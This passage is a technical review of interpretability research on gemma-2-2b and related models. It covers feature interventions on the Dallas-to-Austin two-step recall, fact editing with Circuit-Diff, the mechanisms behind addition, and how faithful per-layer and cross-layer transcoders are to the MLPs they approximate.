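The swap and the linked graph probably come from different transcoders. Hanna and colleagues say they ran this case study with the 2.5-million-feature CLT, which has about 98,000 features per layer according to Hanna and Piotrowski. But all 21 distinct features in the linked graph have numbers below 16,384, which would have a chance of about one in 22 quadrillion if the numbers were spread evenly over the larger range. The per-layer transcoders and the smaller CLT both have 16,384 features per layer, so the numbers fit either, but Neuronpedia lists the graph under the per-layer set.

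The prompt also differs between the paper's text ("Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is") and the figure with the probabilities ("Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in"). The fall from 44.1% to 8.7% therefore shouldn't be read as a measurement of the six per-layer "Texas" features in the linked graph.

Lin ran three simpler tests on the Dallas graph on Neuronpedia:

- Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas".
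- Suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York.
- Adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento".

The first two results are more informative together. The model still gave the right state without "capital", and it still gave a state capital, though the wrong one, without "Texas". If Gemma only had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, it should still have answered "Austin" when Texas was suppressed. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof, which seems fair for single demonstrations.

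Adding a California feature also produced "Sacramento" without a separate step to suppress Texas. Much of the larger swap's effect may therefore have come from its California half.

The tutorial notebook in Hanna and colleagues' library reproduces findings from the Haiku paper, and readers can use it to repeat the experiment with per-layer features. Loading gemma-2-2b with the transcoder set named "gemma" selects the per-layer transcoders, while each CLT has its own name.

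*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* provides the best evidence from per-layer transcoders against the objection about large multipliers. Its test of state and country groups needed multipliers of only zero and two.

### Other states and other questions

Birardi and Paulo tested the swap much more widely, using the 2.5-million-feature CLT. They took one city from each of the 50 states and tried to replace each state's capital with every other, for a total of 2,450 swaps. They first multiplied the original state's features by −2 and the new state's by 20, then tried other strengths if that failed. They did not freeze attention during these interventions. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new capital.

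The labelled groups succeeded in 72.8% of swaps, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the features with the most influence. These controls rule out the explanation that any large disturbance would produce a successful swap. But 72.8% is again a best-case rate, because it comes from searching over groups and strengths for each pair. The best single combination at the default strength succeeded in 43.6% of swaps.

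The separate combinations are more useful for the question of a middle step. Each type of question has an input (the city), a middle step (the state) and an answer (the capital). Success rates at the default strength were:

| Question | Input only | Middle step only | Answer only | Middle step and answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
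| Author of a character's book | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Founder of a product's company | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Amplifying "answer" features is a weak test of two-step recall, because some of them directly promote the new answer. The middle-step column is a better test. The evidence for a middle step is strong for books, where replacing only the book worked six times as often as replacing only the author. The advantage is smaller for states, and for companies and painters, replacing only the middle step worked less often than replacing only the answer. The weak result for painters may be partly due to the question, since a painter's name already includes the first name that the model has to give.

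The low success rate for cities is puzzling because, if the model derives the state from the city, a new city should lead to a new state and then a new capital. The original city's token vector may stay in the residual stream, so early layers can still derive the old state from it. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that input features represent what the model reads, whereas the other two types represent what it should produce. Adding city features to the best combination made it worse.

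When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital. The swap had changed the state, but the model hadn't combined the new state correctly with "capital". In swaps to Oklahoma, a multiplier of 20 often made the model begin with a fragment of programming code. Reducing the multiplier to 5 fixed 37 of 42 failed pairs, so too strong an intervention can hide a real effect as well as exaggerate one.

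Even with the best combination for each pair, only 34.9% of the state swaps were clean at the first generated token, meaning that the new capital's logit rose, the old capital's fell, and the new one ended higher. With random features, 15.3% of pairs gave a clean swap after a similar search. Random features also suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did in three of the four types of question. A fall in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the appearance of the new state's capital is much stronger evidence.

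In Birardi and Paulo's swaps to "Austin", the hand-made feature groups from Neuronpedia's Dallas graph worked for 38 of 49 states. They needed an average of only four amplified features and a median multiplier of 2. Using the most influential features instead worked for at most six states, even with 100 features. No swap succeeded when the labels were shuffled among the features in the hand-made groups.

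This would be the most convincing result for the per-layer graph, because the changes are so small. But the hand-made groups use the per-layer numbering, and the same number refers to a different feature in the study's CLT. Anyone relying on the result should first check that the program amplified the intended features.

### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

Friedman and Song edited facts in Gemma's weights, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, in order to find the features related to each fact. Their method, Circuit-Diff, published in September 2026, has four main steps:

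1. Edit the fact with MEMIT, an existing technique that makes small changes to MLP weights, here in layers 3 to 10.
2. Build graphs of the original and edited models on the same prompt with the same transcoder, the 426,000-feature CLT.
3. Find the features that became active ("appeared") or inactive ("disappeared"), and rank them by how much their influence on the answer changed.
4. Optionally, keep only features whose activation changed by more than is typical on prompts about unedited facts.

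The filter is important because an edit changes much of the graph. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the nodes in the edited graphs counted as new, and 27% of the nodes in the original graphs counted as having disappeared. After filtering, 14% of nodes had increased in activation and 3% had decreased.

Of the features that disappeared when the edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the top one promotes French tokens and another fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris". New features include ones for Roman history, the legend of Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. One feature at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" promotes "Italy", although the expected answer is only a city.

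The model does not need Italy to answer which city the tower is in, yet after the edit it also associates the tower's name with Italy. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" features above "Dallas" could likewise be part of what the model associates with Dallas, active whether or not the question requires the state. Their presence is therefore compatible with a direct route to "Austin", and only interventions can show whether the model uses them.

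Friedman and Song tested their selected features by patching them in the original model. Features that had appeared should raise the new answer, and features that had disappeared should lower the old one when suppressed. As a baseline, they patched an equal number of features with the most influence on the relevant answer. Over 24 edits, patching the top 5% of features as a group changed the answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit, by these amounts:

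| Test | Circuit-Diff | Influence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was clearly better than the baseline at finding features that produce the new answer. For suppressing the old answer, it was no better than the baseline when the filter was off and worse when it was on. With single features instead of groups, the baseline did better in most conditions. Circuit-Diff led only when raising the new answer with the filter on and at least 5% of the features selected. An ordinary graph of the unedited model may therefore be enough to find the features that support its current answer.

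There are also reasons to be cautious about the effect sizes. Gemma's logits can only range from −30 to 30, so a fall of more than 40 would cover over two-thirds of that range. Friedman and Song used multipliers of up to eight in either direction and reported each group at its most effective strength. Such strong suppression may be why the two unfiltered groups look so similar. Some of the features that appeared also recur in about a dozen unrelated edits, which suggests they respond to the editing technique rather than the new fact.

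These edits change facts that the model recalls in one step. A further experiment could edit only the fact that Dallas is in Texas, replacing Texas with, say, California, and then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer "Sacramento" would be strong evidence that Gemma identifies the state before the capital, and the test wouldn't require multiplying any features. "Austin" would be harder to interpret, because edits don't always carry over to other uses of a fact.

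### How much of the answer goes through Texas

The "Texas" representation has a causal effect on the answer. Suppressing it made the model give the capital of a different state, and changing the state group moved the answer in the expected direction even at modest strengths. A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these results by itself.

The size of this effect on an ordinary run is still unclear. Suppose 60% of the support for "Austin" came through Texas and 40% directly from Dallas. A strong enough swap to California could still overcome the direct support and produce "Sacramento", just as it would if all the support came through Texas. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the route through Texas is the only one.

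Two experiments could separate the routes. One is to set all the "Texas" features to zero, add nothing in their place, and measure how much support for "Austin" remains. Any remainder would be an upper limit on the direct route, since missing features and error nodes can also carry the Texas signal. The other is to replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt while holding the "Texas" features at their values from the Dallas prompt and the "California" features at zero. If the model still answers "Austin", the middle step can produce the answer without the name Dallas.

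The balance could also vary by city, and the Dallas graph covers only one prompt. A direct link is most plausible for cities that often appear together in text, like Dallas and Austin, and less so for a small town and a capital that few texts mention together. Birardi and Paulo tested 50 cities, but all with the same kind of question. Their swaps also rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, perhaps because Gemma gives those states' capitals a low probability to begin with.

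## Addition: what the graphs show and miss

Unlike the Dallas prompt, addition raises the question of whether a graph of one answer can reveal a general method, because the same rule covers every pair of numbers. In the best-known attempt to answer this, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95".

The features active on "=" were labeled by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting each feature's activation on a 100 × 100 grid. Diagonal lines mean the feature responds to particular sums, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to particular last digits in both numbers. Within this narrow set of prompts, the plot fully describes what the feature does.

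The graph has several parallel paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of last digits, which then activates features for sums that end in 5. On another, features for the rough size of each number lead to features for a sum of about 92. A third path has intermediate precision. Together the paths single out 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model, though less clearly.

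They tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, as expected if the paths are separate. This one answer is probably too little evidence to explain the 8 as the last digit of 9 + 9, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the lookup features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

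### Why addition takes a lookup step

It would be simpler to have a feature that responds to every pair of numbers with a given sum. Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that no such feature can exist at the step where the two numbers first meet. A feature there adds up a contribution from each number, so its pre-activation for $a+b$ has the form $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. For any two sums $a+b$ and $a'+b'$, swapping the second numbers leaves the total unchanged:

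$$h(a,b) + h(a',b') = h(a,b') + h(a',b).$$

If the feature is active on both original sums, each term on the left exceeds the threshold $\theta$. The terms on the right then add up to more than $2\theta$, so at least one of them exceeds $\theta$.

A feature that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The proof assumes that attention patterns and normalisation factors stay the same from one sum to the next, which is only roughly true in a real model.

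A lookup feature avoids the problem. Suppose it has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9. It fires on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, and also on the swapped pairs, 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which have the same last digits. A feature in a later layer can then detect every sum that ends in 5 by adding up ten lookup features, one for each last digit of the first number.

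Some properties of a sum don't need this extra step. A feature that adds the last digits of the two numbers and has a threshold of 9.5 fires exactly when there is a carry. This matters for gemma-2-2b, which needs the carry before the sum's last digit.

### What changes in gemma-2-2b

Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, according to the Gemma Team's report on the model, so "36+59=" becomes six tokens: 3, 6, +, 5, 9 and =. Haiku's graph covers "95" as a whole, but Gemma predicts "9" first and then, with that digit added to the prompt, "5", so each digit needs its own graph.

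In 36+59, the tens digits add up to 8, and the answer starts with 9 only because 6 + 9 produces a carry. The graph for this first token might contain a carry feature but no "6 plus 9" lookup feature, even if Gemma adds in much the same way as Haiku. The natural place to look for last-digit lookup features is the graph for "36+59=9", where the next digit is the last one.

Gemma might also get the first digit without working out the carry. An estimate of the sum that is off by no more than 4 gives a number from 91 to 99, and all of these start with 9. A better test compares 36 + 53 = 89 with 36 + 54 = 90, where adding 1 to the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer. If features for last digits raise "9" relative to "8" on the second sum, that would be evidence of a carry. The circuit-tracer library can use the difference between the logits for "9" and "8" as the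 target.

Splitting numbers into digits also requires more steps from attention. Gemma processes the "3" in "36" without access to the next token, so it can only determine at a later token that the 3 means thirty. Attention heads must then move information about the right digits to "=". A standard graph freezes attention, so it would show which digits reached "=" but not how the heads distinguished tens from ones.

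The published Gemma examples offer little evidence on any of this. When Anthropic released the tools, it said it had already used them to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations. The Gemma graphs in the paper by Hanna and colleagues concern grammar, state capitals and a Spanish sentence, and the descriptions of their library's demonstration notebooks don't mention addition. Wizwand's *Circuit Compression on Gemma-2-2B Digit Addition*, a benchmark table from May 2026, gives accuracies between 51% and 62% for five methods, but no features or interventions. Haiku's parallel paths are therefore a hypothesis to test in gemma-2-2b.

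Anyone can generate an addition graph for Gemma on Neuronpedia in seconds, but labelling it is harder. The machine-written labels in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* were too coarse for arithmetic, probably because they come from ordinary text, where a feature for "ends in 6" and one for "about 36" may both seem to fire on numbers in general. The grid of 10,000 sums would separate them, and running it on a model of Gemma's size takes little compute because each sum is so short. A user should first check that Gemma gets the sums right, since the 18-layer model did much better with "calc:" in front of the sum.

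### Lookup tables or trigonometry

In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a different account of addition, starting from how language models represent numbers. They found that a number's representation resembles a helix. One part grows with the number, and other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle $360° \times n/T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

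With a period of 10, for example, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle of 5. With a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°, and these add up to 342°, the angle of 95. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate answer, and the circles with shorter periods make it precise.

Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure and instead contain lookup features for particular combinations of inputs. They conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in an MLP's output, but not the relations between different inputs. For instance, a circle of last digits might become ten separate features. The graph for a number ending in 6 would then have a "6" node, but nothing in the graph would show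 that 6 lies between 5 and 7 or that 9 is next to 0.

Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict between the accounts. They regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. Some of these features have grids like those of neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with periodic functions. Ameisen and colleagues concede that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, could be artefacts of the circular representation.

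The trigonometric account is also incomplete. Some important features in the Haiku graph respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and periodic functions don't describe these features well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles and size component preserve much, but not all, of a model's accuracy on addition.

### Neurons that multiply

The most detailed account of addition in a model with Gemma's type of MLP is a study of neurons, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with about three times as many parameters as gemma-2-2b. They first trained on many prompts to search for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum, and checked that moving the values along these directions from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected. They then looked for neurons that write to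 those directions.

Only 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, met the criterion. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero left accuracy at 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period.

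These neurons can do something that transcoder features can't. Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Adding angles requires exactly this kind of operation:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

In principle, four gated neurons are enough for this formula. One of a neuron's two readings passes through a smooth gate function $g$, which nearly removes negative values. But $g(z) - g(-z) = z$ for the gates in both models, so two neurons with opposite signs can together compute an exact product. The proof that addition needs a lookup step therefore applies to Gemma's transcoders but not to its MLPs. If a Gemma graph contains lookup features, they could come from how the transcoder approximates multiplication rather than from a lookup table in the model.

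Feucht and colleagues found some direct evidence of multiplication. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. But on plain sums, both readings of every neuron responded to both numbers, so the formula probably oversimplifies what Llama does there.

Feucht and colleagues' results also show how similar a periodic neuron and a lookup feature can look. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, responds to both "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", much as a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 7" would. On a single prompt, the two could be impossible to tell apart. They caution that the mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama-3.1-8B, so for Gemma it is another hypothesis.

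### Removing the addition features

Transcoder features might not matter much to the model's answers if transcoders only split this mechanism into pieces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on the same layer of Llama. It selected the features in three transcoders that write to the directions Feucht and colleagues had found. Of the 131,072 features in the transcoder it examined most closely, 87 write to these directions. Of these, 63 are neuron features, whose output closely matches that of a single neuron, and the other 24 match less closely.

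They then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output and measured accuracy on addition:

| Removed from layer 18 | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 94.3% |
| Addition neurons | 28 | 23.6% |
| All selected features | 87 | 30.6% |
| Neuron features only | 63 | 75.2% |
| Less aligned features only | 24 | No noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features did about 90% as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder captured most of what this layer contributes to addition. It also kept much of the periodic structure. The selected features cover the same periods as the neurons, and the grids of the 63 neuron features correlate with those of their neurons at 0.78 on average. At least in this transcoder, the geometry is still present in the features' weights and activations, but an attribution graph doesn't show it because it draws features as separate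 nodes.

The researchers consider the 24 less aligned features to be artefacts of incomplete training. Only 10 of them are active on addition prompts, and removing the group had no noticeable effect even at four times the normal strength. But the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Removing the 63 neuron features lowered accuracy by 19 points and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, yet removing all 87 lowered it by 64 points. The paper's main text also reports the fall to 30.6% accuracy as the result of removing only the neuron features, while its appendix reports it as the result of removing all 87.

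If the appendix is right and the strengths were the same, the 24 features matter once the others are gone. Such a contribution may not show up in accuracy, because a model may still pick the right answer after losing a small part of a strong signal but fail after losing the same amount of a weakened one. Removing the 24 features after the 63, at a fixed strength, and recording the correct answer's logit would help settle the question.

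The test also provides little evidence about whether someone using an attribution graph would have found these features. The researchers chose them using directions that Feucht and colleagues had already identified from many prompts, and a graph user starts without those directions.

### From one sum to a rule

A lookup feature in the graph for 36 + 59 is compatible with two methods. The model could have memorised the results for all 100 pairs of last digits, or it could apply a periodic rule that gives 5 here. The two methods differ in how the model handles other sums, which the graph doesn't cover. Lindsey and colleagues point out that discoveries like the trigonometric structure often come from studying many related prompts together.

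Other prompts can also show that a mechanism is more general than any one graph suggests. When asked for the month six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant directions from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because small sums don't require the model to represent hundreds. Even when Llama got the month wrong, the same procedure revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the addition had worked and the error came in the conversion to a month.

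Ameisen and colleagues tried to generalize from one sum by using virtual weights, the dot products of one feature's decoder vector with another's encoder vector, which are the same on every prompt. Many of these weights are misleading, because two features can have a large weight between them but never be active together. To exclude most of the misleading weights, they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

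Most of the remaining links made sense. Features for the individual numbers fed lookup features, and those fed features for the sum, as in the graph for 36 + 59. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers. This is much stronger evidence of a general method than one graph, but it describes the method in terms of transcoder features, so it can't rule out that the model's underlying computation uses multiplication.

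The same analysis is possible with Gemma's existing transcoders. But virtual weights cover only links within one token, and Gemma needs information from four separate digits at the "=" token. The analysis could show how Gemma combines the digits once that information reaches "=", but not how the attention heads move it there and keep track of each digit's place value.

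## Do the features match the model's own mechanisms?

Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing an MLP's output, whether or not it computes that output the way the MLP does. A graph of an addition could therefore contain lookup features even if Gemma's MLPs multiply, and the same kind of mismatch could occur in any graph. A transcoder that also uses the MLP's method is called mechanistically faithful. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. Two methods that give the same outputs on ordinary text may give different ones on unusual text or during an intervention.

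### The right output by the wrong method

Olah's toy model takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It handles each number separately, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. Transcoders trained on random lists learned the same solution. He then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the model processes it the same way as any other.

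A version with three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature adds up the numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result, if positive, to all three outputs. For the list (1, 1, 1), its activation is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which matches the model's. Treating the numbers separately would take three active features, so the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty. But if the first number falls to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

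An attribution graph for (1, 1, 1) would have no reconstruction error and a perfect replacement score, yet it would wrongly link the first number to all three outputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, exposes the mistake:

$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

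When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared. He doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, because a neuron in superposition serves several features at once, and a good transcoder should leave out the side effects. He also points out that a transcoder can differ only so much from the real model's mechanisms, because it has to match the model after every layer with only one nonlinearity.

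### Features that copy neurons

If a transcoder works the way the MLP does, its weights should contain some trace of the MLP's neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and circuit-tracer co-author Mateusz Piotrowski looked for such traces in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A gated neuron reads the MLP's input along two vectors, but when it is strongly active, it responds mainly to a single direction. That direction is the sum of the two reading vectors if the activation is positive and their difference, up to sign, if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector matches one of these directions and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's output vector, with a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on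 the analysis. Two random directions in gemma-2-2b's 2304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain matches this close.

Their gemma-2-2b figures come from the 426,000-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT), not from the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders (PLTs). At layer 17, using a threshold of 0.6, 29% of the CLT's features are neuron features, and they account for 49% of activations. Using a threshold of 0.7, neuron features make up 43% of active features in the first half of the model and 35% in the second half. With PLTs on Gemma 3 4B, that share rises from 22% to 53%.

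Among the nodes of attribution graphs, the share rises with depth in both models. Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 graphs per transcoder from short passages of text, kept the most influential features at each token, and counted neuron features by the 0.6 threshold:

| Model | Features kept per token | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b (CLT) | 100 | 17% | 44% | 49% |
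| gemma-2-2b (CLT) | 10 | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B (PLTs) | 100 | 25% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B (PLTs) | 10 | 13% | 24% | 60% |

Harder pruning barely changes the share of neuron features in the late layers, so these features are influential as well as common. If the Gemma Scope PLTs for gemma-2-2b are similar, roughly half of the late features in the Dallas graph could be neurons, but few of the early features would be. The gemma-2-2b graphs had a median replacement score of 0.66, lower than the 0.8 or so estimated earlier for simple facts, perhaps because ordinary text is harder to explain.

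In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fire about a third as often as the neurons they approximate, on a subset of the same contexts. This selectivity may be useful, because a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, while its weaker activations are harder to interpret.

The small size of gemma-2-2b's standard transcoders is a concern. Each MLP has 18,432 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, but its transcoder has only 16,384 features, too few to represent every unit separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4. They seem to mean the number of features per neuron, which is 1.8 for gemma-2-2b.

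### What the remaining features represent

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with TopK transcoders. A feature counted as recurring if the second run had one with an encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7. Their counts give these rates:

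| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | 94% | 9% |
| About 262,000 | 89% | 3% |
| About 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Most of the other features in these transcoders therefore depend on the random initialization. Many also stayed close to their initial random directions during training.

The result is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders like those in Gemma Scope. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. So at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron, and nobody has explained what they are. Most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved far from their starting directions. It would be premature to dismiss the gemma-2-2b features that don't match neurons as arbitrary.

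The Jacobian test gives a less favourable result for them, and it does use Gemma Scope transcoders, though again for Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

$$J(x) = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top},$$

where $d_f$ is a feature's decoder vector and $e_f$ its encoder vector. The sum can therefore include only neuron features or only the others. In layer 22, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone did just as well, while the others reached only about 0.05. An equal number of the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers.

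The non-neuron features thus help to predict the MLP's output but hardly help to predict how it responds to small changes, much like the memorising feature in Olah's toy model. The neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because their Jacobian is made of parts of the MLP's own Jacobian. The test is also weak evidence about the response to large changes, such as setting a feature to −2 times its value, which Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test.

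### What transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately than an equal number of neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with no correction, gives an error larger than the variance of the output. With a correction, a trained 2560 × 2560 matrix in each layer, neurons match the model's predictions better than transcoders do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained these matrices partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas transcoder training usually targets only the MLP outputs. Some of the neurons' advantage could therefore come from this difference in training.

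Transcoders also have features for fine-grained concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished it from similar text. The text that activated each most strongly contained the pair for 75.6% of the features and 0.0% of the neurons. The result for features depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained, since it was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B.

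The result was the opposite for broader concepts. Across 113 tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron in gemma-2-2b beat the best single transcoder feature on 87 and lost on 8. The test used a skip transcoder with 131,000 features, so the result may not hold for Gemma Scope.

One example shows how a transcoder can improve on neurons. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", several neurons in layer 22 activated, but none represented only red. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "Teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features that fired only on "red", each approximately a weighted sum of four neurons. But in the Gemma Scope graph, the relevant features each tracked one of the neurons, and one still responded to both "red" and "transparent".

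Gemma Scope transcoders also give attribution graphs higher replacement scores at 10 to 100 active features per token, but some of the steps that count as explained may not be steps the MLP itself computes.

### Graphs made of neurons

Arora and colleagues use the model's own neurons as nodes instead of learned features. Their graphs therefore have no reconstruction errors, but the edges are harder to define. A gated neuron multiplies two readings, and there is no unique way to divide credit for a product. If the readings are 3 and 4, removing either one loses the full 12, so crediting each with its full effect would give a total of 24. Arora and colleagues fix the gate's curve at its value on the prompt and halve the credit, which gives each reading 6. These add up to 12, but the equal split is a convention. With transcoders, the edges follow exactly from the equations, but the equations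 only approximate the MLP.

Arora and colleagues tested circuits made of neurons on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons active, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. These circuits did as well as ones made of sparse autoencoder features, but the study didn't compare neurons with transcoders. They report that further results from gemma-2-2b support the same conclusion.

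They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 257 neurons with high attribution in the graph, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, as it did in gemma-2-2b. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one layer-23 neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

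A middle step through Texas can therefore appear without a transcoder, which makes it less likely that the step in Gemma's graph is an artefact of the transcoders. But the neuron graph is no easier to read. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand and concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

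A CLT can stray further from the model than a PLT, because one of its features can stand in for work that the model spreads over many layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training actively encourages this. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An early CLT feature can write directly to later MLP outputs, so it can supply a result that the model computes in several steps.
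2. Some early features have to be active anyway, to reconstruct the early MLPs.
3. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers costs little, while activating another feature in a later layer costs much more.
4. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, but doesn't reward preserving the intermediate steps.

If an early feature can predict a late result well enough, training should then favour the shortcut.

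How much a CLT favors one feature with several decoder vectors over several separate features depends on the type of CLT. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4.

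Lange and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Layer 0 makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in layer 1 combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed every output perfectly with no active features in layer 1. Its layer-0 features acted as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four combinations where both pairs differ. Removing the layer-1 neuron breaks the real network, but the CLT's graph omits the layer-1 step. PLTs trained on the same network recovered both steps.

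A lookup table works here because there are only 16 inputs. Language has far too many combinations for a table, so a shortcut through early features might need more features than a solution that follows the model's own steps. The evidence is mixed on whether the first premise holds often enough to matter in a language model.

The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers throughout. Lange and colleagues also compared graphs of gemma-2-2b on several dozen prompts. Contributions to the top logit built up fairly evenly across layers with the Gemma Scope PLTs, but nearly all came from the first two layers with Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT. This difference doesn't by itself show that steps are missing, because a CLT that correctly merged a chain of near-duplicates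 would also shift contributions to earlier layers.

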